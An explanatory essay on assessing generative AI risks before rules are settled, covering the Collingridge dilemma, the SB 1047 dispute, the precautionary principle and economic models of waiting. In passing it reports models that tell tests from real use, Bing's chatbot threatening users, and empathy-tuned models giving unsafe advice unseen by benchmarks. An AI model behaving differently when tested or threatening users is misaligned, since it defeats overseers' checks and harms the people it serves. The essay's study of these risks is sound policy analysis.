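# Assessing the Risks of Generative AI Before the Rules Are Settled: When to Act and How to Test

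## What is being assessed, and why the evidence comes late

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as chatbots, image generators and coding assistants, produce text, images, code, sound or actions in response to instructions. Most are built on a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task and which companies build into many products. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time. Governments have to judge what could go wrong with these systems, how likely and how serious it would be, and what to do about it. They have to do this while the technology changes from month to month and much of the law on it is missing.

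Generative AI is hard to assess partly because of how developers build it. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the older predictive kind, such as a program that scores loan applicants. Developers train a predictive model for one task, using past cases with known outcomes, and then count how often it is right on cases they held back. Anyone with the same data and measure can repeat the count. A language model instead learns by filling in missing words across a huge body of text. In the process it forms an internal representation of language that is useful for a wide range of tasks nobody trained it for. An assessor cannot establish whether such a model works by testing it on a held-back set of right answers, because it has no single purpose.

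### One model, thousands of products

A drug is easier to assess than generative AI because it has a dose, a group of patients and an outcome to count, which make a trial possible. The United States made rigorous clinical trials compulsory for new drugs after thalidomide caused severe abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies, as Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) recount in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation at All?*

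A general-purpose model has none of these until somebody puts it to use, and the uses have little in common. Wang and colleagues give examples of possible harms: unsuitable material in children's stories, invented facts and leaked client secrets in a law office, insecure code in programming, and discrimination in hiring. Testing the model on its own catches few of these problems, because the harm depends on the instructions, any further training and the people who receive its output. The company that built the model may not know what others have adapted it to do. Regulators who want one rule for every use tend to rely on what the uses share, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it, which are easy to measure but poor guides to harm.

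Wide use of a model also spreads its faults. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) is the fullest survey of the evidence. More than 100 experts wrote or advised on it, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It notes that a small number of models now underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one flaw can appear in all three at once. Repairing the flaw after release disrupts every service that depends on the model.

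### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

In everyday speech "risk" covers anything that might go badly. The stricter usage goes back to Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), which, as *Toward a Commonly Shared Public Policy Perspective for Analyzing Risk Coping Strategies* recounts, kept the word for what people can measure and used "uncertainty" for what they cannot. *Back to WHAT?*, an article on research ethics in the Covid-19 pandemic, adds a third category:

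- Under **risk**, the assessor knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Flying is the standard case. Eguiluz and colleagues put a passenger's chance of a fatal crash in the United States or Canada in 1959 at 1 in 25,000 for each departure, and the recent figure for the United States or the EU at 1 in 29 million. Such figures exist because aircraft take off millions of times and somebody counts the crashes.
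- Under **uncertainty**, the assessor can name the outcomes but has no probabilities for them. Anyone can describe a criminal group using a model to help shut down a power grid. There is no record of past cases from which to work out how often to expect it.
- Under **ignorance**, even the list of outcomes is incomplete. What years of daily conversation with an AI companion do to a child may belong here, since hardly anyone has had time to study it.

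Generative AI presents all three, often within the same product. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) concludes that "risk" is the wrong word for some AI technologies, because neither the probability nor the size of the harm can be calculated. This is a good reason not to put a single confident figure on such harms, but a weaker reason not to assess them at all, since older fields have faced the same problem. The National Academies' *The Nature of Risk Assessment* (1983), a founding text on cancer-causing chemicals, notes that the largest animal study then on record used 24,000 animals and could only find the dose that raised tumours by 1%, while regulators cared about risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Several mathematical curves fitted the animal data about equally well but diverged at the low doses people encountered. The 1983 text therefore counts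 verbal descriptions of risk as assessment too, and requires an account of the uncertainty alongside any estimate.

### Assessing, managing and regulating

The same National Academies committee distinguished risk assessment from risk management, and most later work keeps that distinction. Risk assessment describes the possible harm and its extent. For chemicals it has four steps: establish whether the substance causes the disease, relate the dose to the number of cases, measure how much people take in, and combine these into an estimate. Risk management is the choice among possible responses, which the committee wrote needs value judgments about which risks are acceptable and which costs of control are reasonable. Regulation is the narrower set of binding rules by which a state carries out some of those choices. For example, a company that voluntarily delays a product to reduce a risk is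 practicing risk management, but not regulation.

AI specialists define assessment slightly differently. Bengio and colleagues treat it as one part of risk management and include comparing the estimated risk with criteria for what is acceptable. The comparison may be technical, but somebody still has to choose the criteria. For example, new data can correct the claim that a model doubles a novice's chance of writing working malware, but no experiment can settle whether that increase is too large.

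Any such claim also needs a baseline. The risk an AI system adds to what people could already do without it is usually called marginal risk. A chatbot that repeats instructions a determined amateur could find in a library adds little. Bengio and colleagues report that some companies define their tolerance for risk this way, but include existing AI models as well as other technologies in the baseline. This can hide a cumulative increase in risk. If five models come out in turn and each raises the success rate of some attack by one percentage point over the model before it, every release looks harmless compared with its predecessor, but the success rate ends up five points higher than it would be without any of them.

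### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the best-known account of the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harms, people must foresee them while they can still change the technology, which seldom happens. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes the central passage: in a technology's early stages, when control is possible, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, and once the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

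Croy (1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Now the damage is easy to measure, but change is hard because so many other technologies have developed around the car and would have to change with it.

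Collingridge thought the dilemma was manageable, though people often cite it as proof that control is hopeless. He looked for ways to keep technologies changeable rather than relying on prediction. Above all, he preferred decisions that are easy to correct, where mistakes show up quickly, do little damage and can be reversed without great expense. Genus and Stirling list other methods from the book, including keeping several technical options alive, avoiding very large and capital-intensive systems, and curbing the dogmatism of experts. Collingridge's standard for decisions applies fairly well to AI. A company that offers a model through its own online service can alter or withdraw it, but one that publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can never recall them. Publishing is therefore the harder decision to correct, though it may still be worth it for the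 sake of research and competition.

Croy found a flaw in this answer. Keeping a technology correctable costs money, and nobody can say how much to spend without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge said nobody could know. Croy's solution was to treat foresight as a matter of degree. The electric car of 1990 was also new, but people could forecast its effects far better than anyone in 1908 could have forecast those of the car. This seems right, and it is a large part of the case for assessing new technologies early, because even a rough estimate helps show where the ability to reverse course is worth paying for.

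Control of technological risks since 1980 has also worked better than the most pessimistic reading of the dilemma would suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article covering about forty years of mostly environmental and safety regulation, finds that control worked fairly well where a new technology did harm in a familiar way, as with most air pollutants. It also worked for aviation and nuclear power, where competent operators run a limited number of facilities with several layers of protection. It worked less well where the harm came about in a new way, where the harm depended on how people responded to the technology, or where the technology was a diffuse and loosely defined capability. Generative AI closely fits the last two descriptions, and some of its risks also fit the first.

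### Why the evidence comes late

Foresight alone would not solve the problem, because law is slow even when lawmakers know what they want. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) uses the established term "pacing problem" for the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. Major legislation takes years to draft, negotiate and put into force, while the best AI systems improve noticeably within months.

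Bengio and colleagues describe a third difficulty, the "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act on weak evidence, they may entrench useless or harmful measures, but waiting for strong evidence may leave people exposed in the meantime. This is closely related to the Collingridge dilemma. Collingridge feared that the technology would become entrenched, and here a bad rule can become entrenched too.

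One explanation for the slow evidence has four parts. The dilemma over when to act comes mainly from gaps in the science and from developers holding information that no one else has. Market failures and slow institutions make it worse, and would cause problems even if the evidence were available.

Developers cannot fully predict what a new model will do or explain why it gives a particular answer, and good test results do not guarantee good behaviour in use. In one experiment cited by Bengio and colleagues, researchers further trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of the more reliable versions, so those tests would not have revealed the change.

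Companies usually say little about the data they use to train their models. They have some legitimate reasons, including trade secrets and security. But researchers have shown that removing certain material from the training data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats. An outside assessor who does not know what the data contained cannot tell whether the developer took that precaution.

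**Market failures.** When someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a real person without consent, the victim bears the harm and the developer bears little of it. The developer therefore has less reason than society does to pay for research into how often this happens and how to prevent it. Competition also discourages testing, since a company that delays a model to test it further may lose customers to one that does not.

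**Slow institutions.** Some governments decide which models need closer scrutiny by the amount of computing power used to train them. This rule was reasonable when it was drafted, but developers have since found that they can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer while it answers, which a threshold based on training does not measure.

Some of these difficulties have eased. More capable models now have published weights, so outsiders can study them directly, and China, the EU and the United States have begun to introduce measures such as safety evaluations, disclosure and incident reporting. But Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes the tests harder to trust.

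Assessors also lack settled rules. In July 2026, Carvão and colleagues described a great volume of AI legislation around the world, including hundreds of bills in the US Congress and state legislatures, but little agreement on what works. The EU has a comprehensive AI Act that sorts uses by level of risk. The US federal government revoked its 2023 executive order on safe AI and set out in 2025 to remove regulation, while California, as Eguiluz and colleagues note, placed legal duties on the developers of frontier models. Much of the remaining governance is voluntary. Twelve companies published or updated their own safety frameworks in 2025, and only a few jurisdictions have started to turn such practices into law. As of late 2026, the same model can be subject to binding law in one jurisdiction and only to its developer's voluntary commitments in another.

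### The steps of an assessment

Standards use different terms for much the same sequence of steps. A government worried that criminals will use a new model for cyberattacks would go through them roughly as follows.

1. **Set the scope.** Officials decide whose safety is at stake and how much risk they will tolerate. It is better to do this before the results arrive, when nobody yet has a result to defend.
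2. **Find the risks.** They look for early signs of trouble (horizon scanning) and map how an attack would unfold, who would want to carry it out and at which points the model would help (threat modelling).
3. **Estimate likelihood and harm.** Where there are no statistics, specialists give probabilities through a structured procedure (expert elicitation), and analysts combine them in a risk model.
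4. **Test the model.** Testers act as adversaries to find its failures (red-teaming), check whether it can carry out particular dangerous tasks (capability evaluation), and compare how people perform with and without it (an uplift study). The results often send the analysts back to their estimates.
5. **Compare the result with the tolerable level.** A threshold fixed in advance can trigger a stated action, and a developer's promise to take that action is an if-then commitment. Bengio and colleagues found no established way for anyone to check a developer's own judgment that a risk is acceptable before release.
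6. **Decide.** The model goes out, goes out with safeguards or to selected users only, or stays in.
7. **Watch it in use.** Incident reports and monitoring show what the tests missed, and the search for risks starts again with that knowledge.

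## Whether to act now or wait: the arguments

One of the fullest public arguments about when to regulate AI was over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it to cover only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether these models could cause catastrophic harm, for example by helping someone create a new pathogen or shut down an electric grid, and take reasonable steps against any danger they found. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), they would also have been liable for harm, and would have had to give the state attorney general their safety plans and be able to switch off any model they still controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

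Hardly anyone in the dispute wanted to do nothing. Newsom (2024) agreed in the veto message that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the preceding month. In this debate, "acting" means placing legal duties on developers to address harms that nobody has yet observed, and "waiting" means holding off on such duties while research continues.

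### The case for waiting

Newsom's main complaint was that SB 1047 regulated size instead of danger. A small, specialised model could be as dangerous as a huge one and escape the bill, while a huge one would face strict duties even when a customer used it for something trivial. People would feel safe from dangers the law did not cover. The expert study Newsom requested after the veto, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), supported part of this complaint. It found that developers now needed less computing power to reach a given level of performance. A fixed threshold therefore lets more capable models through over time.

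Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, defend such thresholds as a stopgap. Until governments have agencies that can evaluate a model's risks directly, cost and computing power may be the only workable measures, and the harm from a mistake depends on what the threshold triggers. If it only requires companies to register their models, a company with a harmless model fills in some unnecessary forms. This is a fair answer to the concern about catching harmless models, but it doesn't address the dangerous models that the threshold misses.

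Opponents also expected the bill to slow innovation and help the largest companies. In a letter to Wiener published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that small firms seldom train advanced models and instead build on ones that bigger companies give away. If bigger companies became liable for what others did with their models, they would stop giving them away, and small firms would lose access to them even though the bill never mentions those firms. Lofgren added that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off at any moment. The business lobby CalChamber (2024) reported that Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, had a similar worry about universities, where students and researchers already had far less data and computing power than the big companies. In the R Street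 Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, eight trade groups and think tanks pointed out that legislators had cut the bill's promised public computing cluster for researchers to a feasibility study.

Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, answered that the $100 million threshold excluded nearly all developers and that the shutdown duty ended once a model was no longer under its developer's control. Companies could not avoid the duties by leaving the state, because they applied to anyone doing business in California. Earlier predictions that companies would leave over the state's privacy law had also proved wrong. Wiener wrote much less about liability for what other people do with a published model, which was the part of Lofgren's argument that mattered most to small firms.

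Safety rules need not ruin an industry, as the history of seat belts shows. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the US government made belts compulsory in new cars in 1968, over the industry's opposition. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues cite an official estimate that belts have saved more than 8,900 lives a year over the past four decades, and note that the rule did not price people out of cars or make American carmakers less competitive. The example is weaker support for *early* rules, because by 1968 Americans had been counting road deaths for decades.

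Another reason to wait is that fears of new technology often fade. *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, a 2023 paper by Grady and Castro for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, describes a cycle of early trust, rising panic, deflating fears and moving on. Nineteenth-century newspapers blamed novels for murders and suicides. In the 1920s, after recordings had brought jazz into the home, the press blamed it for delinquency and a Heidelberg physician blamed it for tooth decay. The American musicians' union banned its members from recording in 1942 because it thought records would put them out of work. The public took to each technology anyway, and the alarm died down. Grady and Castro placed generative AI in the stage of rising panic and asked lawmakers to hold off on rules aimed at it.

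Nobody inside such a cycle can tell whether the fear is false. A sceptic in 1980 could have placed warnings about global warming in the same stage. Grady and Castro's cases also come from books, music and film, so they are more relevant to fears for artists and young readers than to fears of cyberattacks. The musicians gave up their ban in return for royalties, which suggests that the panic was partly about a real dispute over pay that somebody had to settle.

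The most careful argument for waiting concerns the standard of proof. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Bommasani, Arora and 15 colleagues wrote that "highly committal policy" should rest on evidence that meets a high standard. They did not define the phrase, but it presumably covers measures that are expensive to obey or hard to repeal. They warned that a major law passed without a clear understanding of the risk may do more harm than good, and they found no solid evidence behind the computing thresholds then in force in the EU and the United States. Lofgren made the same point about SB 1047 in practical terms, arguing that the bill relied on tests and standards that did not exist yet, so a developer could not have confirmed with any confidence whether its model was capable of "critical harm".

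Wiener replied that legislators who wait for complete standards will never legislate. The federal standards agency had already issued draft guidance, and the largest developers had promised the White House and an international summit in Seoul that they would run much the same tests. The bill would have turned those promises into law. It seems odd to call a test too immature to require when companies already advertise that they perform it, though a court would need a clearer standard than a company needs to publicize its testing.

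### The case for acting early

For the worst harms, a high standard of proof may be impossible to meet in time. An article in Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, observed soon after the veto that direct evidence of an AI catastrophe could come only from the catastrophe itself, which everyone hopes to avoid. Legislators therefore have to use other kinds of evidence. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues note that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict the damage, and they count modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical comparison as evidence alongside observed harm. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and suggests that it could ask them to do the same for the most severe AI risks. These comparisons help, but they make AI risks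 seem better understood than they are. Physicists could calculate the effects of an explosion from a settled theory, but no such theory connects a model's test scores to the number of people it will hurt.

The case for acting is strongest where a mistake is permanent, as with published model weights or an escaped pathogen. Legislators can repeal a needless rule, so on this view it is better to err by regulating. But rules can also be hard to undo, and an early rule can shelter an industry for a long time if the industry helps to write it. Tobacco, usually cited in favor of acting, is an example. The first US regulation, in 1966, required only a single mild sentence on cigarette packets. The companies had lobbied for that sentence in place of a stronger one, and weak federal rules then overrode states that wanted to go further.

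Early choices about the technology itself can last even longer. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues use the internet as their main case. Its designers wrote the first protocols for a small community of people who trusted one another. By 1976 researchers had documented 339 computer-related crimes from a single year, with an average loss of $544,000, and warned that existing systems were very hard to secure. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the machines on the network but lost control of it, and it compromised 5 to 10% of them within a day. Courts dealt with the student, but the weaknesses remained, and by the time the internet was a commercial network it was too late to rebuild its foundations. AI may be following the same path. According to *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), it is becoming integral to US critical infrastructure faster than anyone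 can put safeguards around it.

This history does not settle whether an early rule would have been a good one. The researchers of 1976 knew that systems were insecure, but that does not mean a legislator could have written the right security standard for a network that barely existed. The same open design also let anyone connect easily, and much of the internet's value came from that. The case supports early work on security more clearly than it supports any particular early law.

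### Who produces the evidence

The remaining argument for acting now is that the people who create the risk also control most of what anyone can learn about it. Casper and colleagues develop this argument furthest. They accept that evidence is essential to policy, but they argue that the evidence on AI is biased in predictable ways, so a government that follows it passively will neglect certain problems.

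Some of the bias in the evidence comes from what companies choose to disclose. When Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023, users found that it sometimes became hostile and threatened them. Microsoft fixed the behaviour but never published an account of the technical and organisational choices behind it, which would have helped other researchers. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues cite the 2024 edition of an index of developers' openness, in which the major companies scored an average of 31% for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15% for disclosing their models' effects on society.

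Risk assessments are also biased toward harms that are easy to measure. Researchers can easily catch a model that insults an ethnic group and train it to stop. Subtler associations remain after this training, and people study them less because they are harder to measure. A record of past performance also doesn't show harms that have never happened before. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times without disaster, and engineers took some false comfort from that before its tenth launch.

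Casper and colleagues also look at who does the research. AI researchers are richer than most people, and a few countries supply most of them, so they may overlook harms that fall elsewhere, such as caste discrimination in India. An analysis of 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019 found that their authors mostly valued performance and seldom mentioned users' rights. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023.

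The argument from disclosure is much stronger than the rest because it does not depend on anyone's motives. An outsider who cannot see a company's test results cannot correct for any bias in them. Counting a company's papers, by contrast, does not show that it distorted any of them. Campaigners have incentives too, and Grady and Castro complain that they attract funding by raising alarms.

### Tobacco, oil and AI

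More harshly, Casper and colleagues argue that in earlier disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, industries promoted biased science and then said the evidence did not yet justify action. They print three quotations that are hard to tell apart, without their sources, and ask the reader to guess who said what. The quotations come from a cancer doctor testifying against tobacco regulation in 1965, the physicist Fred Singer arguing against climate action in 1990, and Lofgren and other members of Congress opposing SB 1047 in 2024.

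Tobacco companies and Exxon publicly cast doubt on dangers that their own research had found. A 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. The cigarette companies' research agreed, but they paid for public statements that stressed doubt. A 1998 settlement cost them more than $200 billion over its first 25 years. In 1968, a report for the American Petroleum Institute warned of melting ice caps and rising seas. Exxon's scientists later forecast global warming with considerable accuracy, while the company called such forecasts speculative.

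The comparison with AI fails in one important way, however. In 1965 the evidence against cigarettes already existed, and the people demanding more were ignoring it. In 2024 nobody, including the bill's supporters, had much evidence on AI-assisted pandemics or loss of control over AI systems. The similarity of the quotations proves little, because an honest researcher facing a false alarm would use the same words as a dishonest one facing a real danger. The quotation about AI is also milder in context. Almost identical sentences in Lofgren's own letter of a week earlier concern only the treatment of openly published models, and they rely on a federal study from the previous month that had recommended monitoring such models instead of restricting them.

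Unlike tobacco companies, several AI companies have published alarming results about their own products. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues use the tobacco and oil cases but don't assume that AI developers share those industries' motives. They add that people can avoid most of the harm from cigarettes by not smoking, but nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society. If anything, this difference strengthens the case for regulating AI.

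Both sides also choose historical cases by how they turned out. Grady and Castro cite alarms that proved false, while Casper and colleagues cite denials that proved false, so neither set of cases shows how often early warnings about technology are right. The tobacco comparison still supports the narrower point that when only companies hold the evidence of harm, the public learns of it late, whether the companies hide it from malice, fear of lawsuits or indifference.

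Casper and colleagues raise one more similarity. Five of the seventeen signatories of the 2024 call for evidence-based policy had industry ties that the document did not list, including a vice president of AI research at Meta and the founders of several AI companies. The document should have disclosed these ties. They are a good reason to check its argument, but they don't justify dismissing it.

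### The precautionary principle

Much of the case for early action rests on the precautionary principle, a rule from environmental policy. Versions of the principle differ greatly in strength.

The **weak form** appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It states that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This removes one excuse for delay but does not oblige anyone to act, and the words "cost-effective" still require a comparison of costs and benefits.

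The **strong form** shifts the burden of proof from the public to the person who wants to carry out an activity. Under the Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and campaigners issued in 1998, that person has to show that the activity is safe. For AI, this would mean a licensing system in which developers have to satisfy a regulator before release.

SB 1047 was much closer to the weak form. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" and stressed that it contained no licensing regime. Newsom's own message effectively accepts the weak form without naming it, so a general argument about "precaution" would not have settled the matter.

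The standard objection to the strong form of the principle is that delay carries risks too. A model that finds flaws in software can help criminals break in, but if a regulator keeps it off the market, defenders lose a way to find and repair the same flaws. Each choice threatens serious harm and nobody can prove either one safe, so the principle forbids both. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long made this argument. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of self-driving cars, which face resistance although they are safer than human drivers. People who argue for caution seldom mention those who die in ordinary crashes in the meantime.

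One way to save the strong form of the precautionary principle is to apply it only to ruin, as Nassim Taleb and colleagues proposed in 2014. By ruin they meant harm that is irreversible and spreads through a whole system. An engineered pandemic might qualify, but a car crash would not. This version no longer forbids everything, but someone must decide which AI systems carry a risk of ruin. Narayanan and Kapoor, in a passage from their book *AI Snake Oil* that Casper and colleagues quote, reply that there are no past data from which to estimate that probability. They are right about the data, but a regulator can still ask for a specific account of how the harm would happen and evidence that a model can perform the difficult steps. This requirement is needed because otherwise anyone could stop any technology by imagining a disaster.

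### Rules on substance and rules on process

Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. Thin evidence can justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to introduce a labelling rule, because labels provide the missing information.

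The paper lists fifteen measures of this sort. Governments would set up institutes to study AI. Developers would register frontier models, document each model's purpose and how much computing power it used, assess its risks, and have an independent party assess them too. They would also describe their security and shutdown procedures, report serious incidents, and monitor their models after release. The law would protect whistleblowers. By the paper's count in February 2025, the EU had nine of the fifteen fully in place, while Canada and the UK each had only the institute. No jurisdiction had a measure letting courts compare a defendant's safety documents with those of rival developers.

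That last idea matters because a firm that looks for risks and records them may currently be worse off in court than one that never looked. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, since an email in which an engineer describes a defect can lose the company a lawsuit. If every developer must keep such records, none can protect itself by writing nothing down, and an unusually careless record counts against the developer that kept it.

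Companies might object that fifteen duties are too many, but the biggest developers have already promised to do several of them. Another worry is that disclosure will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that it would do so only by persuading people. That is fair, but it means process rules are less neutral than they look. They also call the downside of registration practically negligible, which cannot be true of every item on the list, since an independent assessment takes expert time and may delay a release. Governments also need people who can understand the results, or they will collect many documents and learn little from them.

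The boundary between process rules and substantive rules is also blurry, and SB 1047 contained both. Its duty to test was a process rule, and its duty to take reasonable steps against a danger was a substantive one. Wiener defended the bill mostly as process regulation, and Newsom vetoed it mostly as substantive regulation.

### Where the two camps have met

The distinction nonetheless made agreement possible. Fei-Fei Li, an opponent of SB 1047, was one of three leaders of the expert study that Newsom requested, and Rishi Bommasani, first author of the 2024 call for strong evidence, was a lead writer. The study, published in June 2025, takes no position on any bill. But it recommends requiring companies to publish information about their safety practices and testing, legally protecting whistleblowers and outside researchers who examine models in good faith, and creating a system for reporting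 harmful incidents. The 2024 document had already favoured more transparency, mostly as a matter for further study, but by 2025 many of the same people wanted governments to require it.

New evidence had also arrived in the nine months after the veto. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on a test in their field. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. People who had wanted to wait for evidence could say that waiting had worked. But nearly all of this evidence came from tests that the developers ran themselves and published at their own discretion, and process rules would end the public's dependence on that discretion.

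The study's short cases of successful regulation support this middle course. US regulators judge pesticides on toxicity studies, re-evaluate them as knowledge improves, and allow exemptions for emergencies. Building codes became strict and detailed through much trial and error, and they have not stopped builders from putting up houses. In both cases the authorities acted and kept learning. The study notes that the analogy is limited because a state can inspect a building inside its borders, while a model can reach users from anywhere.

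### Resilience

Kapoor and colleagues take a newer position that focuses on society rather than on the models. They argue that resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, is the most neglected defence against AI risks and should become central. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and powerful models to remain widely available, so they think neither careful training nor attempts to stop models spreading will be enough. They build on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which compares AI to electricity and the internet. On this view, the pace of change depends more on how fast people and organisations adapt than on what the models can do.

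Building resilience partly avoids the dispute over evidence, because it can be justified without first proving a marginal risk from AI. A hospital that can keep treating patients when its computers fail is better off whether or not an attacker used AI, and so is a town with backup power. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing a technology can provide valuable time, but object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself.

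Resilience also takes time to build, however. Utilities replace equipment over decades, and someone has to pay for spare capacity that sits unused in good years. If Pendleton and colleagues are right that critical infrastructure is already adopting AI faster than safeguards are being put in place, then voluntary investment is not keeping up, and some of this work will also require rules. Even good defences may respond too slowly to a fast-spreading pathogen, in which case prevention would still be necessary.

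### What still divides the camps

The deepest disagreement is about how soon serious harm could arrive. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues report that some experts think the gravest harms are decades away and others think they could arrive within months. The *Transformer* article allows 24 months to pass a law after a warning sign appears. People who expect the harm sooner than that would need the law in place first, while those who expect organisations to adopt AI slowly can wait for the sign. Better evidence about how quickly capabilities lead to real effects would change more minds on this question than further argument about principles.

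The two sides also disagree about which mistakes are harder to correct. Those who favour waiting point to rules that outlive their purpose and open models that are never released, while those who favour acting now point to published model weights and insecure infrastructure. Formal models of delay are attempts to quantify these possibilities.

People who agree on the need to produce evidence can still disagree about how to act on it. Suppose a required test shows that a model helps novices with some of the steps towards a biological weapon. Under the strong form of precaution, the developer would have to prove the model safe before release, while Bommasani, Arora and colleagues would ask how much the model adds to what a search engine already offers. Both groups could support if-then commitments and still disagree about which findings should trigger action. Wiener and the *Transformer* article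 want the law to hold companies to their safety promises now, before any such trigger has been reached, because competition gives companies a reason to break them. Their opponents have not yet explained what else would hold companies to those promises.

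## Calculating the value of waiting

Economists treat the timing question as an investment problem. Postponing an irreversible decision until better information arrives may bring a gain, which they call the option value of waiting. "Waiting" here means holding back the technology, whereas in the dispute over SB 1047 it meant holding back the rules.

Suppose a government must decide whether schools should adopt an AI tutor that they could not remove once they had rebuilt their teaching around it. The tutor brings a benefit worth 1 in each of two years. There is a 20% chance that it is harmful, in which case it also does damage worth 4 a year, for a net loss of 3. Officials value next year's results at 90% of this year's. On average, adoption yields a gain of 0.2 a year, because the expected damage is 0.8. Suppose also that, if the tutor is harmful, researchers have an even chance of finding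 out within a year without any school using it. Waiting a year gives up the first year's expected gain of 0.2. But there is a 10% chance that the tutor is harmful and researchers find out in time, which avoids a loss of 3 in the second year, or 2.7 at today's value. That is worth 0.27 on average, so waiting is better by 0.07.

If researchers can learn nothing until pupils use the tutor, the 0.27 disappears and the government has given up 0.2 for nothing. Most of the disagreement among economists about delaying AI is over how much researchers can learn before people use it.

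Delay also needs a purpose. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, cites earlier management research that counts a delay as a real option only if whoever waits has a credible right to act later, a limited loss in the meantime, and a real decision to make at the end. A pause with no research programme fails the last test, since officials would face the same choice afterwards with the same knowledge. The speed of learning matters too. In a climate policy exercise in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting to cut emissions can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early cuts are better if learning is slow and a tipping point may be close.

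### A model in which use reveals the harm

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, put the question of how people learn at the centre of a simple model. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, imagines a planner who counts the benefits and harms to everyone and chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. Adoption, x, runs from 0 (no use) to 1 (full use). The other quantities are:

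- b, the benefit of full adoption in one period
- d, the damage it does in one period if AI is harmful, where d is larger than b
- µ, the planner's initial probability that AI is harmful
- δ, the value today of 1 received in the next period.

If AI is harmful, the planner finds out after the first period with probability x₁, the share adopted in that period, so the harm is certain to be discovered under full adoption and cannot be discovered without any. If no harm appears, the planner's estimate of the probability of harm falls from µ to µ(1 − x₁) / (µ(1 − x₁) + 1 − µ). For example, a planner who starts at 30% and sees no harm at half adoption lowers that estimate to about 18%.

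In the school example, where b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, the answer depends on the assumptions. A planner who can never learn anything should adopt if the benefit exceeds the expected damage, which means µ is below b/d, or 0.25.

**If adoption is reversible**, the planner can adopt everywhere, find out, and withdraw the technology if it proves harmful. The first period yields b − µd. In the second period the planner earns b if AI is harmless, which has probability 1 − µ, and nothing otherwise. The total is

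b − µd + δ(1 − µ)b

and this is positive when µ is below (1 + δ)b / (d + δb), which is 1.9/4.9, or about 0.39. At µ = 0.3 the planner expects to lose 0.2 in the first period but gain 0.63 from the second, so the experiment is worth 0.43. Partial adoption is never best here. A pessimistic planner who adopts only a little bears some of the damage without learning enough to change course. An earlier draft, Gans (2024), prints a minus sign in the denominator, which would raise the cut-off to 0.61. That cannot be right, because at µ = 0.5 full adoption loses 0.55.

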